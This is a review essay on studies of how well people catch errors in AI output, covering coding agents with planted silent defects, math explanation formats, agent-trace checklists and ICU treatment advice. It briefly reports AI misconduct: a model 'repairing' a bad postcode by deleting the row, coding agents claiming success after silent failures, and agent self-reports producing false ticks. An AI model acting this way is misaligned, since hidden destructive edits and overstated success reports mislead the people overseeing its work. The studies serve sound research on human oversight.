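People who saw no explanation rated the false claims slightly higher than the true ones. Those who saw the steps told them apart almost perfectly, but the interface had already marked each false claim, and the step that contradicted it, in red. Participants could get the right answer by believing the red marks, as they could by believing the notice that their AI was overconfident. No group saw the steps without the marks, so the experiment can't show how much the steps themselves helped.

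The code gives better evidence that people can detect false claims without help, because nothing in it was marked. People who saw it rated false claims 2.4 points lower than true ones, although 16 of the 30 had beginner's coding skills or none. They still considered the chatbot fairly reliable, even though four of the ten claims they had seen were false.

The experiment tested claims in text. The StepMIND system explains AI-made charts step by step, but Law and colleagues mention it only as related work and give no evidence that it helps people find errors. *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (2026) argues that evaluations should test whether users can identify errors such as data combined or totalled incorrectly. A useful test of step-by-step displays would include one group that sees the steps without colours and another that sees some marks in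 the wrong place.

The marks could realistically be wrong, because in practice another AI would have to decide what to highlight. In *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization*, Kashireddy, Fariha and Jasim (2026) planted five faults in a table of 100 emergency calls and asked four AI models to find and repair them. All four found a missing value, but only GPT-5 detected that different places had the same coordinates. No model could repair a stray comma that had pushed values into the wrong columns, even with hints.

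Some attempted repairs would have made the errors harder for a person to find. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dealt with a corrupted postcode by deleting the whole row. A second AI agent, assigned to review the repairs, caught the deletion. Otherwise, the chart would have shown one fewer emergency call, with no odd postcode to make anyone suspicious.

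## AI-written code with hidden defects

Programmers often rely on automated tests to catch mistakes made by coding agents, AI systems that write and edit code by themselves. But a test catches only the mistakes it covers. *Looks Fine to Me* planted defects that its tests did not cover, to see whether programmers would look further after the tests passed.

The 36 participants knew at least basic Python, and each did six short tasks. In each task, they asked an agent to write one function. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They could move on only once the code passed a built-in set of checks, which the instructions said covered only basic functionality.

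The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed the checks for the third, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants saw their results from the first round before starting the second.

### A bill without refunds

In the billing task, the function should add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds, and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's version left out refunds too, instead of subtracting them.

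| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| $40 charge | $40 | $40 |
| $40 charge and a cancelled $25 charge | $40 | $40 |
| $40 charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

A test reveals this defect only if it includes a refund, so even a sensible test of cancellations would miss it. An equal charge and refund make the error obvious because the total should be zero. Participants could also find the mistake by reading the code.

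They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%), but the share varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 min |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 | 10.1 min |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 min |
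| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first-listed status, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 min |
| Attendance | Drops people who attend a second class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 min |
| Class times | Merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 8.7 min |

The overall figure therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The billing defect may have been easy to notice because people know that a refund should lower a bill. The defect in the class-times task was only a "less than or equal to" sign where the code needed "less than".

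The published figures also imply that six participants resolved both of their silent defects, 16 resolved one and 14 resolved none. So 61% of participants resolved at least one, but the group as a whole resolved only 39% of the silent defects.

Advanced programmers resolved 57% of their silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though the sample included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference.

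### Where the checking stopped

The researchers used participants' messages, test runs and edits to work out how far each of the 71 cases had progressed.

| Stage | Cases that reached it | Misses that got no further |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | 6 relied on the required checks alone |
| Did some extra checking | 65 | 23 checked only in a general way |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 5 checked the wrong risk |
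| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 did not recognise what it meant |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 did not fix it |
| Resolved the defect | 26 | |

Participants corrected two more defects without first checking a specific risk, which brings the total corrected to 28 (39%). If those two count as noticed, participants noticed 32 defects (45%).

In 29 of the 43 misses, the participant had not checked any relevant risk. Many of these participants had run other checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Most participants who produced evidence of the defect understood it, which suggests programmers mainly need help deciding what to test. One participant realised that the supplied example never mixed capital and lower-case letters, tried an input that did, and saw the code fail.

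Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for missed ones. A team leader could not have used these ratings to decide which code to review again.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones. But they gave these ratings after finishing, and finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough.

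The study gives no false-alarm rate, although it included 72 tasks in which the agent's code was correct. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) measured both misses and false alarms. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a function's result breaks a rule. The 86 programmers recognised 74% of correct AI-written assertions but caught only 49% of faulty ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a positive criterion (c) of about 0.3, meaning they were poor at telling correct assertions from faulty ones and somewhat reluctant to reject any.

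### Better results after feedback

Participants resolved 27.8% of silent defects in the first round (10 of 36) and 51.4% in the second (18 of 35). They did extra checking about equally often in both rounds (about 92% and 91% of cases), but the share of cases in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. When they had produced revealing evidence, they recognised the defect in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

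Seeing their results probably helped, because participants learned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. One said that failing a task they had felt good about made them suspect "a trap in the questions". But practice on three tasks may also have helped, and no comparison group continued without seeing results. The correct, silently defective and visibly failing tasks came in the same order in both rounds, so an observant participant might have guessed where the next hidden defect would be.

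At work, programmers may not learn which defects they missed until much later, so the first-round figure may be closer to ordinary practice. Even in the study, the results hardly affected confidence on tasks with silent defects. Average confidence on those tasks was 4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

### Ten minutes or six

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. These times cover the whole task, including reading the instructions, waiting for the agent and, for people who found the defect, repairing and retesting the code, so they don't show how long detection took. For example, someone who notices the missing refunds after four minutes and spends six more fixing them has a task time of ten minutes but a detection time of at most four. Detection time is unknown for tasks where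 participants missed the defect.

Longer checking may lead people to notice a defect by giving them time to try more cases. People may also check longer because they have already noticed something, since a programmer who suspects the refunds has a reason to keep testing. Time alone was not enough. Participants spent longer on average on the class-times task than on billing, but only one of twelve resolved its defect.

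The programmers studied by Kaufman and colleagues took 27% longer when they caught a faulty assertion (123.0 seconds) than when they wrongly accepted one (97.1 seconds), even though they did not have to repair anything. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the difference was 86%. Repair may explain much of the larger gap, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

Programmers may also have spent some of the extra 26 seconds checking a suspicion they already had. In a separate study, ten programmers talked through their reasoning as they judged assertions. They used a counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they thought an assertion was wrong, and in 14 of those they were confirming an earlier suspicion. However, people who wrongly rejected a correct assertion took only five seconds longer than those who accepted it, so suspicion did not always lead to much extra checking.

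The time before a user responds at all is a cleaner measure. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) recorded it for 55 students using a tool that suggested single lines of code. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as one that made a counter go down when it should go up. Students who looked at suggestions for longer tended to accept fewer of the wrong ones, but the correlation was weak (ρ = −0.26). It doesn't establish that looking longer helped, because more careful students may have differed in other ways. Students also passed these tests by not accepting the wrong line, whether or not they had noticed the error.

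To find out whether extra time helps, experimenters could randomly assign some participants to spend at least ten minutes on each task. They could estimate detection time separately by recording when a participant first mentions the defect or runs a test aimed at it.

### What a passing check tells a programmer

A passing check may discourage programmers from looking further. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* recalled that when the tests and the required checks both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct", although the instructions had warned against this assumption.

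Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found the same habit in interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them from one company. The developers often treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct, and used failed tests to decide which parts to inspect. This saves them from reading a lot of code, but several recognised that it works only if the tests are good.

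But *Looks Fine to Me* cannot show how much the passing check affected participants, because none of them worked without it. The tasks with visible failures are not a suitable comparison, because their defects were much cruder and a comment explained them. In one version of the billing task, for example, the function returned nothing, which a programmer could notice by running it once.

In a direct test, all participants would review code with the same refund defect, but the check result they saw would vary. One group would see no result, another would see a pass, and a third would see a pass with a note that the check had not covered refunds. Each group would also need to review some correct code, to measure false alarms.

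The closest evidence comes from *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). People who used one version of its tool, which showed them tests, were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly than people without the tool. However, they had to decide whether each test was right, which takes more thought than seeing that a check has passed.

This approach also depends on whether people can recognise a bad test. In an example from Kaufman and colleagues, a function returned the values that two lists had in common, without duplicates. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the right answer is a single 1, but the faulty assertion checked for two 1s. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion caught the fault, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it.

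Newer agents can still miss defects when they test their own work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared 300 requests that coding agents had silently failed with submissions that were accepted. Passing the last test run was not associated with fewer silent failures (odds ratio 1.33, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.98). In 184 of the 300 failures, the agent's last test run had passed and the agent had claimed success. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents failed hidden tests in 45% of the stages where their own checks had targeted every requirement.

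Many developers say they are already more careful with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who reported relying less on test coverage when approving AI-written changes than when approving human-written ones. For AI-written changes, 55.2% said that reasoning through critical cases themselves was sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. Respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation, even when automated checks had passed.

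These surveys show what developers say they do, which may differ from how they actually review code. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

### Vigilance after a visible failure

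A visible failure might make programmers more careful with the next task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure briefly renews attention, which fades after a single success.

The evidence for this is thin, because the 11 cases come from only six people. The difference was only just significant in an analysis that treated each participant as a unit (p = 0.046), and remained significant after adjusting for task difficulty. But a few weaker programmers among the six could have had a large effect on the result.

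The low figure is also hard to explain by fading attention alone. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the failure had helped only briefly, their success rate should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. Perhaps a correct answer after a failure makes people especially trusting, or the six participants were unusual.

Overall, participants resolved about the same share of defects before and after a visible failure, 39% and 40%. (The 40% implies 14 resolved defects, but the two groups above add up to 13.) This comparison is also confounded, because half of the "before" cases came from the second round, when everyone had already seen a failed check in the first.

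A driving study gives stronger evidence that vigilance can be short-lived. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people used a simulated self-driving car while a tablet offered YouTube videos. At two points in one drive, the car swerved strongly towards the next lane for about 20 seconds. The researchers analysed eye movements for the roughly 20 drivers who experienced this early in the drive. These drivers watched the road more after the failure, then less again as soon as the car drove normally, although their trust took longer to recover.

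Even if vigilance lasts, it may not extend to a different kind of fault. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced missed alarms during training became less complacent about the alarms but not about the diagnoses. Similarly, a programmer who has just seen a function return nothing may check that the next one returns a total, but not whether the total includes refunds.

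## Errors planted in step-by-step explanations

One wrong step in an AI's working can make the answer wrong even if every other step is correct. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether the layout of the working affects how many such errors people catch. They had 125 students at two US universities each review ten AI solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four formats. The students marked each solution correct or incorrect and, if incorrect, named the wrong step.

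The errors came from a collection that Li, Wang and colleagues built to test AI models in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024). They had GPT-4 rewrite correct solutions so that one step contained one of nine kinds of error, such as a miscalculation, a wrong unit conversion or a missing step. Three people checked a sample of 180 and judged that 92.5% were as intended. Each student saw one error of each kind and one correct solution.

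### One faulty solution in four formats

One problem is to find the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The sides are 60 and 120 inches, or 5 and 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. Suppose the planted error is dividing 120 inches by 10 instead of 12, which gives a length of 12 feet and an area of 60 square feet.

| Format | How the faulty solution would look |
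|---|---|
| Plain text | "The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches. The width in feet is 60 ÷ 12 = 5. The length in feet is 120 ÷ 10 = 12. The area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet." |
| Interactive text | The same steps one at a time, with buttons to go forward and back. The fourth reads "Length in feet: 120 ÷ 10 = 12" |
| Program-like steps | `width_ft = width_in / 12`, then `length_ft = length_in / 10`, beside a panel with the current value of each variable |
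| Graph | An arrow marked "÷ 10" runs from "120 inches" to "12 feet", which joins "5 feet" to produce "60 square feet" |

All three interactive formats also show the problem and a summary of its numbers on the left, and give each quantity the same colour throughout. In the program and the graph, the two conversions are close together, so a reader may notice that one divides by 12 and the other by 10.

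### What the students caught

| | Plain text | Interactive text | Program-like steps | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Wrong step located | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Mean time per solution | 64.7 s | 59.5 s | 60.1 s | 57.9 s |
| Standard deviation of time | 40.9 s | 35.8 s | 37.9 s | 41.4 s |

Students with each of the three interactive formats did significantly better than those with plain text at judging solutions and locating the wrong step. The evidence is strongest for the graph (p = 0.003 for judging solutions) and weakest for interactive text (p = 0.047). The published statistics imply that a randomly chosen student with the graph would outscore one with plain text about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. The interactive formats did not differ significantly from each other.

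No two formats differed significantly in time. If the standard deviations describe differences between students, the graph's 6.8-second advantage over plain text has a 95% confidence interval of about −14 to +27 seconds. The paper reports a significant overall effect on time, but it prints the same test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for judging solutions, locating errors and time. Three outcomes would almost never produce identical results, so at least two of these are probably copying mistakes.

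Nine of the ten solutions were faulty, so a student who marked every solution incorrect would have scored 90%, more than any group did. Students could therefore score well just by being suspicious. The scores also don't give an exact detection rate, because that depends on how often students accepted the one correct solution. Students caught between 71% and 82% of the errors with plain text and between 84% and 95% with the graph. The graph group must have caught more than the plain-text group, but the ranges for the other two formats overlap with the range for plain text.

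Greater suspicion alone probably does not explain the graph's advantage. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a student who flagged a solution without knowing what was wrong would correctly guess the faulty step at most a quarter of the time. Yet students located the faulty step 19 percentage points more often with the graph.

### When most answers are right

A tool that helps when 90% of answers are wrong may not help when only 10% are. *HoT* (2025) tested a simpler aid, coloured highlights that link facts in a question to where the AI's answer uses them. The 63 students in the study judged answers from a pool in which half were wrong.

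| | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Mean time | 62.4 s | 47.3 s |

Highlights made students about a quarter faster but also more willing to accept answers, including wrong ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.1, compared with 1.4 without highlights. Overall accuracy then depends on m, the share of the AI's answers that are right:

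overall accuracy = m × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − m) × (share of wrong answers rejected).

If 90% of answers are right, overall accuracy is 81.5% with highlights and 78.2% without. If only 10% are right, as in Zhou and colleagues' test, it is 57.8% with highlights and 72.9% without. Accuracy is the same with or without highlights when about 75% of answers are right. Even when highlights raise overall accuracy, users miss more errors. Among 100 answers of which ten are wrong, they would miss 4.5 errors with highlights and 2.8 without.

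Part of the fall in detection may come from the scoring. Students had two minutes to judge each answer, and the researchers counted running out of time as a judgement of "incorrect". Students who ran out of time on a wrong answer were therefore credited with detecting the error, and students without highlights were slower.

Zhou and colleagues' formats also used colour, but their students caught more errors. Separating the steps may have helped. The students had also seen one faulty solution after another, so they had good reason to stay alert even if the layout looked trustworthy. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms and cannot show how the graph would perform with an AI that is usually right.

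### Excluded students and easy problems

Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 students but excluded four who averaged less than 20 or more than 400 seconds per solution, because those students might have been guessing or distracted. The researchers report that they did this after plotting the response times, but do not say which formats the four had used.

The exclusions could substantially affect the time results. The groups had about 31 students each, so adding one student who averaged 400 seconds to the graph group would raise its mean from 57.9 to about 69 seconds, making it slower than the plain-text group. The accuracy results are less sensitive to the exclusions. Even if all four excluded students had used the graph and judged half of their solutions correctly, that group's score would still be about 81.5%.

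The problems were also easy for these students. They come from GSM8K, a collection written for children in grades 3 to 8, and every participant had taken mathematics beyond high school. Many could work out that the bathroom is 50 square feet and reject an answer of 60 without reading the steps. Layout might matter more to someone who can't solve the problem and so depends more on the explanation, although a graph will not help a reader who lacks a fact needed to check a step, such as the number of inches in a foot.

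Real AI reasoning can also be much longer. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (*When the Chain Breaks*, 2026) designed a graph interface for reasoning with dozens to over a hundred steps, after experienced users complained that long reasoning was repetitive and hard to follow. The interface groups the steps and automatically flags suspected errors. They tested it with users through case studies and 16 interviews, so there is still little evidence on whether a large graph helps users detect more errors, as a five-step graph might.

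### A checklist linked to an agent's steps

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, an AI agent that answers questions by browsing the web and records its actions in a trace of text and screenshots. The wrong answers in their experiments were the agent's own mistakes, which the researchers selected in advance.

In an exploratory study, 12 people checked answers using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy. Each kind of summary came with different questions, so the comparison is rough.

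The flowchart did poorly, even though the graph did best in the mathematics study. An arrow marked "÷ 10" shows the operation, which a reader can check immediately. A flowchart box labelled "search for nearby gyms" describes a sensible action but does not show whether the agent did it properly. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the process had seemed reasonable.

For the controlled experiment, the researchers attached a checklist to the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The display also listed the agent's assumptions. Clicking an item took the user to the relevant text and a highlighted screenshot.

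Another 12 people, all employees of a large technology company, checked four answers with the plain trace and four with the checklist. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could browse the web themselves. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Plain trace | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
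| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Mean time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The checklist did not increase the number of errors caught. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to +0.94 standard deviations, so the checklist could have had a moderate harmful effect or a large beneficial one. People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster with the checklist, but there were only 13 catches in each condition, and the confidence interval for this difference includes zero.

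Confidence after accepting a wrong answer rose by 1.2 points, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were also confident after missing defects, but here the display seems to have raised confidence. With the plain trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were 1.4 points less confident than those who accepted a right one, so lower confidence was some indication that the answer was wrong. With the checklist, people were about as confident in wrong answers they accepted as in right ones.

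### How faster review can bring false certainty

For one question, the agent had to name the members of Apple's board who had not held top executive posts at their companies when they joined the board. The correct answer has three names, but the agent gave only Susan Wagner. Users could follow links to evidence about Wagner and quickly confirm that she belongs on the list without learning that two other people are missing.

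If the agent had instead named someone who had been a chief executive, a link to that person's biography could have exposed the error within seconds. But links that don't lead to the error can create false certainty, because someone who has opened every link and found supporting evidence will reasonably feel they have been thorough. Participants often checked parts that were easy to verify, such as calculations, and missed errors elsewhere.

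The ticks may have made this worse. The researchers added them by hand, based on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick, which a user could easily mistake for an independent check.

### Which features deserve the credit

Zhou and colleagues' results support dividing an explanation into separate steps that readers can check, but they do not show that interactivity itself helps. The plain text lacked the side-by-side layout, the summary, the colours and the controls, so comparing it with the other formats cannot separate the effects of these features. The program-like format showed its lines together instead of one step at a time, and its users did about as well as those with interactive text, so the gradual reveal may not be essential. Zhou and colleagues logged every click on the controls but do not report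 whether students who clicked more caught more errors.

The support for links to evidence is mostly that they make checking faster. Besides the agent study, this support comes from *PageGuide* (2026), a browser extension that highlights evidence on web pages. It cut average checking time from 73 to 67 seconds, but the time for wrong answers barely changed (76 and 77 seconds). The display in the agent study combined links with ticks, highlights and a list of assumptions, so its results don't isolate the effect of the links.

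Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, avoided this problem by adding one feature at a time. Twelve people took quizzes about fictional company documents using AI answers, many of which contained planted errors. They could open the documents to check the answers. The quizzes measured whether people ended up with the right information, not whether they noticed the errors.

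| Display | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences highlighted | 84.4% |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Colours and a written explanation | 86.9% |

Only the first step, from no highlights to one colour, brought a clear improvement. Explanations produced no measurable gain, although participants tended to rank displays with more information as more useful. Participants also opened the source documents less often with explanations than with colours alone (about 9 times per 20 answers, compared with 12), but this difference could be due to chance.

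These highlights marked sentences that an AI detector suspected were wrong, unlike those in *HoT*. The detector classified 96.5% of sentences correctly. In a follow-up, Kamei and colleagues reversed its labels on half of the answers. Quiz accuracy was 78.6% on those answers and 90.0% on the rest. The two halves used different questions, so a difference in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

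## Unsafe treatment advice in simulated intensive care

A doctor who doubts an AI's treatment advice can examine the patient as well as read the AI's explanation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch dangerous advice in those conditions. Their mock ward in London had a patient mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the bedside nurse.

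Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each saw six patients with sepsis, a severe infection in which organs begin to fail. For each patient, the physician chose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI's recommended doses with explanations. The physician could change the prescription and ask for a senior colleague's opinion. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the AI's doses if the patient were about to receive them automatically.

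The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Each physician saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones, always starting with a safe one to establish some trust. In the briefing, physicians were told that the AI had done well on past patient records but that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively.

### What counted as unsafe

The researchers defined unsafe advice as extreme under- or overdosing of one or both drugs. They could not create errors by altering correct doses, because nobody knows the best doses for a patient with sepsis. For one patient with infected, leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure, the unsafe advice was to increase the vasopressor dramatically.

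The definition drew on Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, which lists four hazards:

| Patient | Hazardous treatment |
|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour |
| High blood pressure | More than 0.65 micrograms of vasopressor per kg per minute |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid |
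| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | More than 240 ml of fluid an hour |

In the hospital records behind the 2022 paper, clinicians gave the underdose at 54% of the points when a patient's blood pressure was low, perhaps because some of those patients were otherwise fairly well. They gave the overdose at only 2.5% of the points when blood pressure was high. A physician might see an AI's underdose as a normal choice and its overdose as an obvious mistake, so the detection rate would depend on the mix of the two.

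In a companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. They add that the unsafe advice was deliberately extreme, so physicians would probably follow unsafe advice more often if it were less obviously wrong.

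### Stopped or referred to a colleague

| | Unsafe advice (76 cases) | Safe advice (152 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician would stop the AI's doses | 83% | 29% |
| Physician asked for a senior or second opinion | 57% | 36% |
| Either of these | 92% | Not reported |

In their abstract, Festor and colleagues compare a 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice with 29% for safe advice, but only the first figure includes requests for help. With those requests included, the figure for safe advice would be between 36% and 65%, depending on how often rejections and requests for help overlapped.

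The requests for help are also weak evidence that physicians sensed a problem. Physicians had asked for help in 40% of cases before seeing any advice. They failed to stop roughly 13 unsafe recommendations and asked for help with about seven of these (54%). That is close to the 57% for all unsafe advice, so physicians who did not stop unsafe advice were no more likely than the others to ask for help. A second opinion could still protect the patient, because a colleague might catch the error.

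Junior physicians relied more on second opinions, asking for one in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians. Juniors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and seniors stopped 83%, but this difference was not significant.

If every safe recommendation the physicians stopped counts as a false alarm, their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.5. This may understate their sensitivity. Their own first prescriptions varied widely for the same patient, so some probably stopped a "safe" dose because they would have chosen a very different one.

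The 83% may also be higher than it would be on a real ward. The researchers asked each time about stopping the advice, which prompts a safety check, and the physicians had no time pressure or other patients to care for.

In half of the unsafe cases, the "nurse" then made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it.

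### Rejected advice can still change the dose

Physicians changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's advice. Fluid doses moved by an average of 80 ml an hour after safe advice and 40 after unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses moved by 0.01 micrograms per kg per minute after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. The 0.08 shift is twice the typical distance (0.04) between one physician's first dose and the group average.

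Unsafe vasopressor advice shifted physicians' doses more than safe advice did, mainly because it was further from their initial doses. Among the 19 physicians in the companion paper, final doses were 0.30 from the unsafe advice and 0.04 from the safe advice. If the two samples are comparable and all the shifts were towards the AI's dose, physicians moved about a fifth of the way to the advice in both cases (0.08 of 0.38 for unsafe advice and 0.01 of 0.05 for safe advice). Festor and colleagues also found that the share of the distance physicians moved did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

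Suppose a physician first prescribes 0.10, sees unsafe advice of 0.60 and moves a fifth of the way, to 0.20. If the physician then refused to let a machine give 0.60, a test that records only whether users reject bad advice would count the advice as stopped, even though the prescribed dose had doubled. In the simulation, however, the physicians most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion.

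### Whether the explanations helped

Only 19 of the 38 physicians provided usable eye-tracking data, and this group had a smaller share of senior physicians (32%, compared with 55% overall). They averaged 960 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, compared with 700 when it was safe. They did not look significantly more at the patient, monitor or chart, so there was no visible sign that they were investigating why the advice might be wrong.

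The screen showed four explanations: how much better the AI rated its advice than the alternatives, the predicted effect on the risk of death, the five most important pieces of patient data, and the three past cases that had influenced the AI most. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. The difference was not significant, but Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect one. Because the average was a quarter higher with unsafe advice, the results do not show that physicians ignored the explanations when they needed them.

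Even reading the explanations closely might not have helped, because the explanations for a given patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. They could reveal an error only if the physician noticed that they did not fit the recommended dose. Every physician saw explanations, so the experiment did not measure how many errors physicians would have caught without them. Physicians rated the explanations as useful (3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4), but those who rated a type of explanation highly did not look at it more.

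An earlier experiment by the same team, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), did include advice without explanations. In it, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed the same two drugs for patients described on a computer. Compared with doctors who saw no advice, those who saw an AI's recommendation prescribed fluid doses that differed by 90 ml an hour, or 85 ml if the recommendation came with an explanation. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.05 with or without the explanation. The explanation did not make the advice more persuasive, but the experiment did not test whether it helped doctors reject dangerous advice.

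The companion paper suggests a better design with six groups, combining safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none.

### Nurses with predictions, annotations, both or neither

A 2025 study of nurses by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods in *npj Digital Medicine* comes closer to that design. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten real past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

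All participants saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, they also saw an AI's percentage prediction of an emergency, annotations that marked relevant data, both, or neither.

The researchers report in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that nurses performed 53% to 67% better with AI predictions than without them when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

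The caption to the article's chart defines these percentages as the change in nurses' concern relative to how well they distinguished emergencies from non-emergencies without AI, not as percentages of patients or decisions. If unaided nurses gave emergencies an average rating of 7 and non-emergencies a 3, the 4-point gap would count as 100%.

| AI prediction for an emergency patient | Change in concern | New rating |
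|---|---|---|
| None | | 7 |
| Most correct | +2.1 to +2.7 points (53% to 67% of 4) | 9.1 to 9.7 |
| Most misleading | −3.8 to −4.8 points (96% to 120% of 4) | 2.2 to 3.2 |

On this reading, "100% worse" means that nurses are as relaxed about an emergency patient as they normally are about a stable one. This fits the researchers' statement that misled nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. The caption could also mean that the gap itself changed by these percentages. The 4-point gap would then shrink to 0.2 points or reverse to −0.8, so nurses would either be unable to tell the two groups apart or get them slightly the wrong way round. Judgement collapses on both readings, but the collapse is larger on the first.

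The percentages also come from the two extremes of the AI's performance. There were only ten cases, so each extreme must depend on very few patients, no matter how many nurses judged them. A different set of emergencies could give quite different figures.

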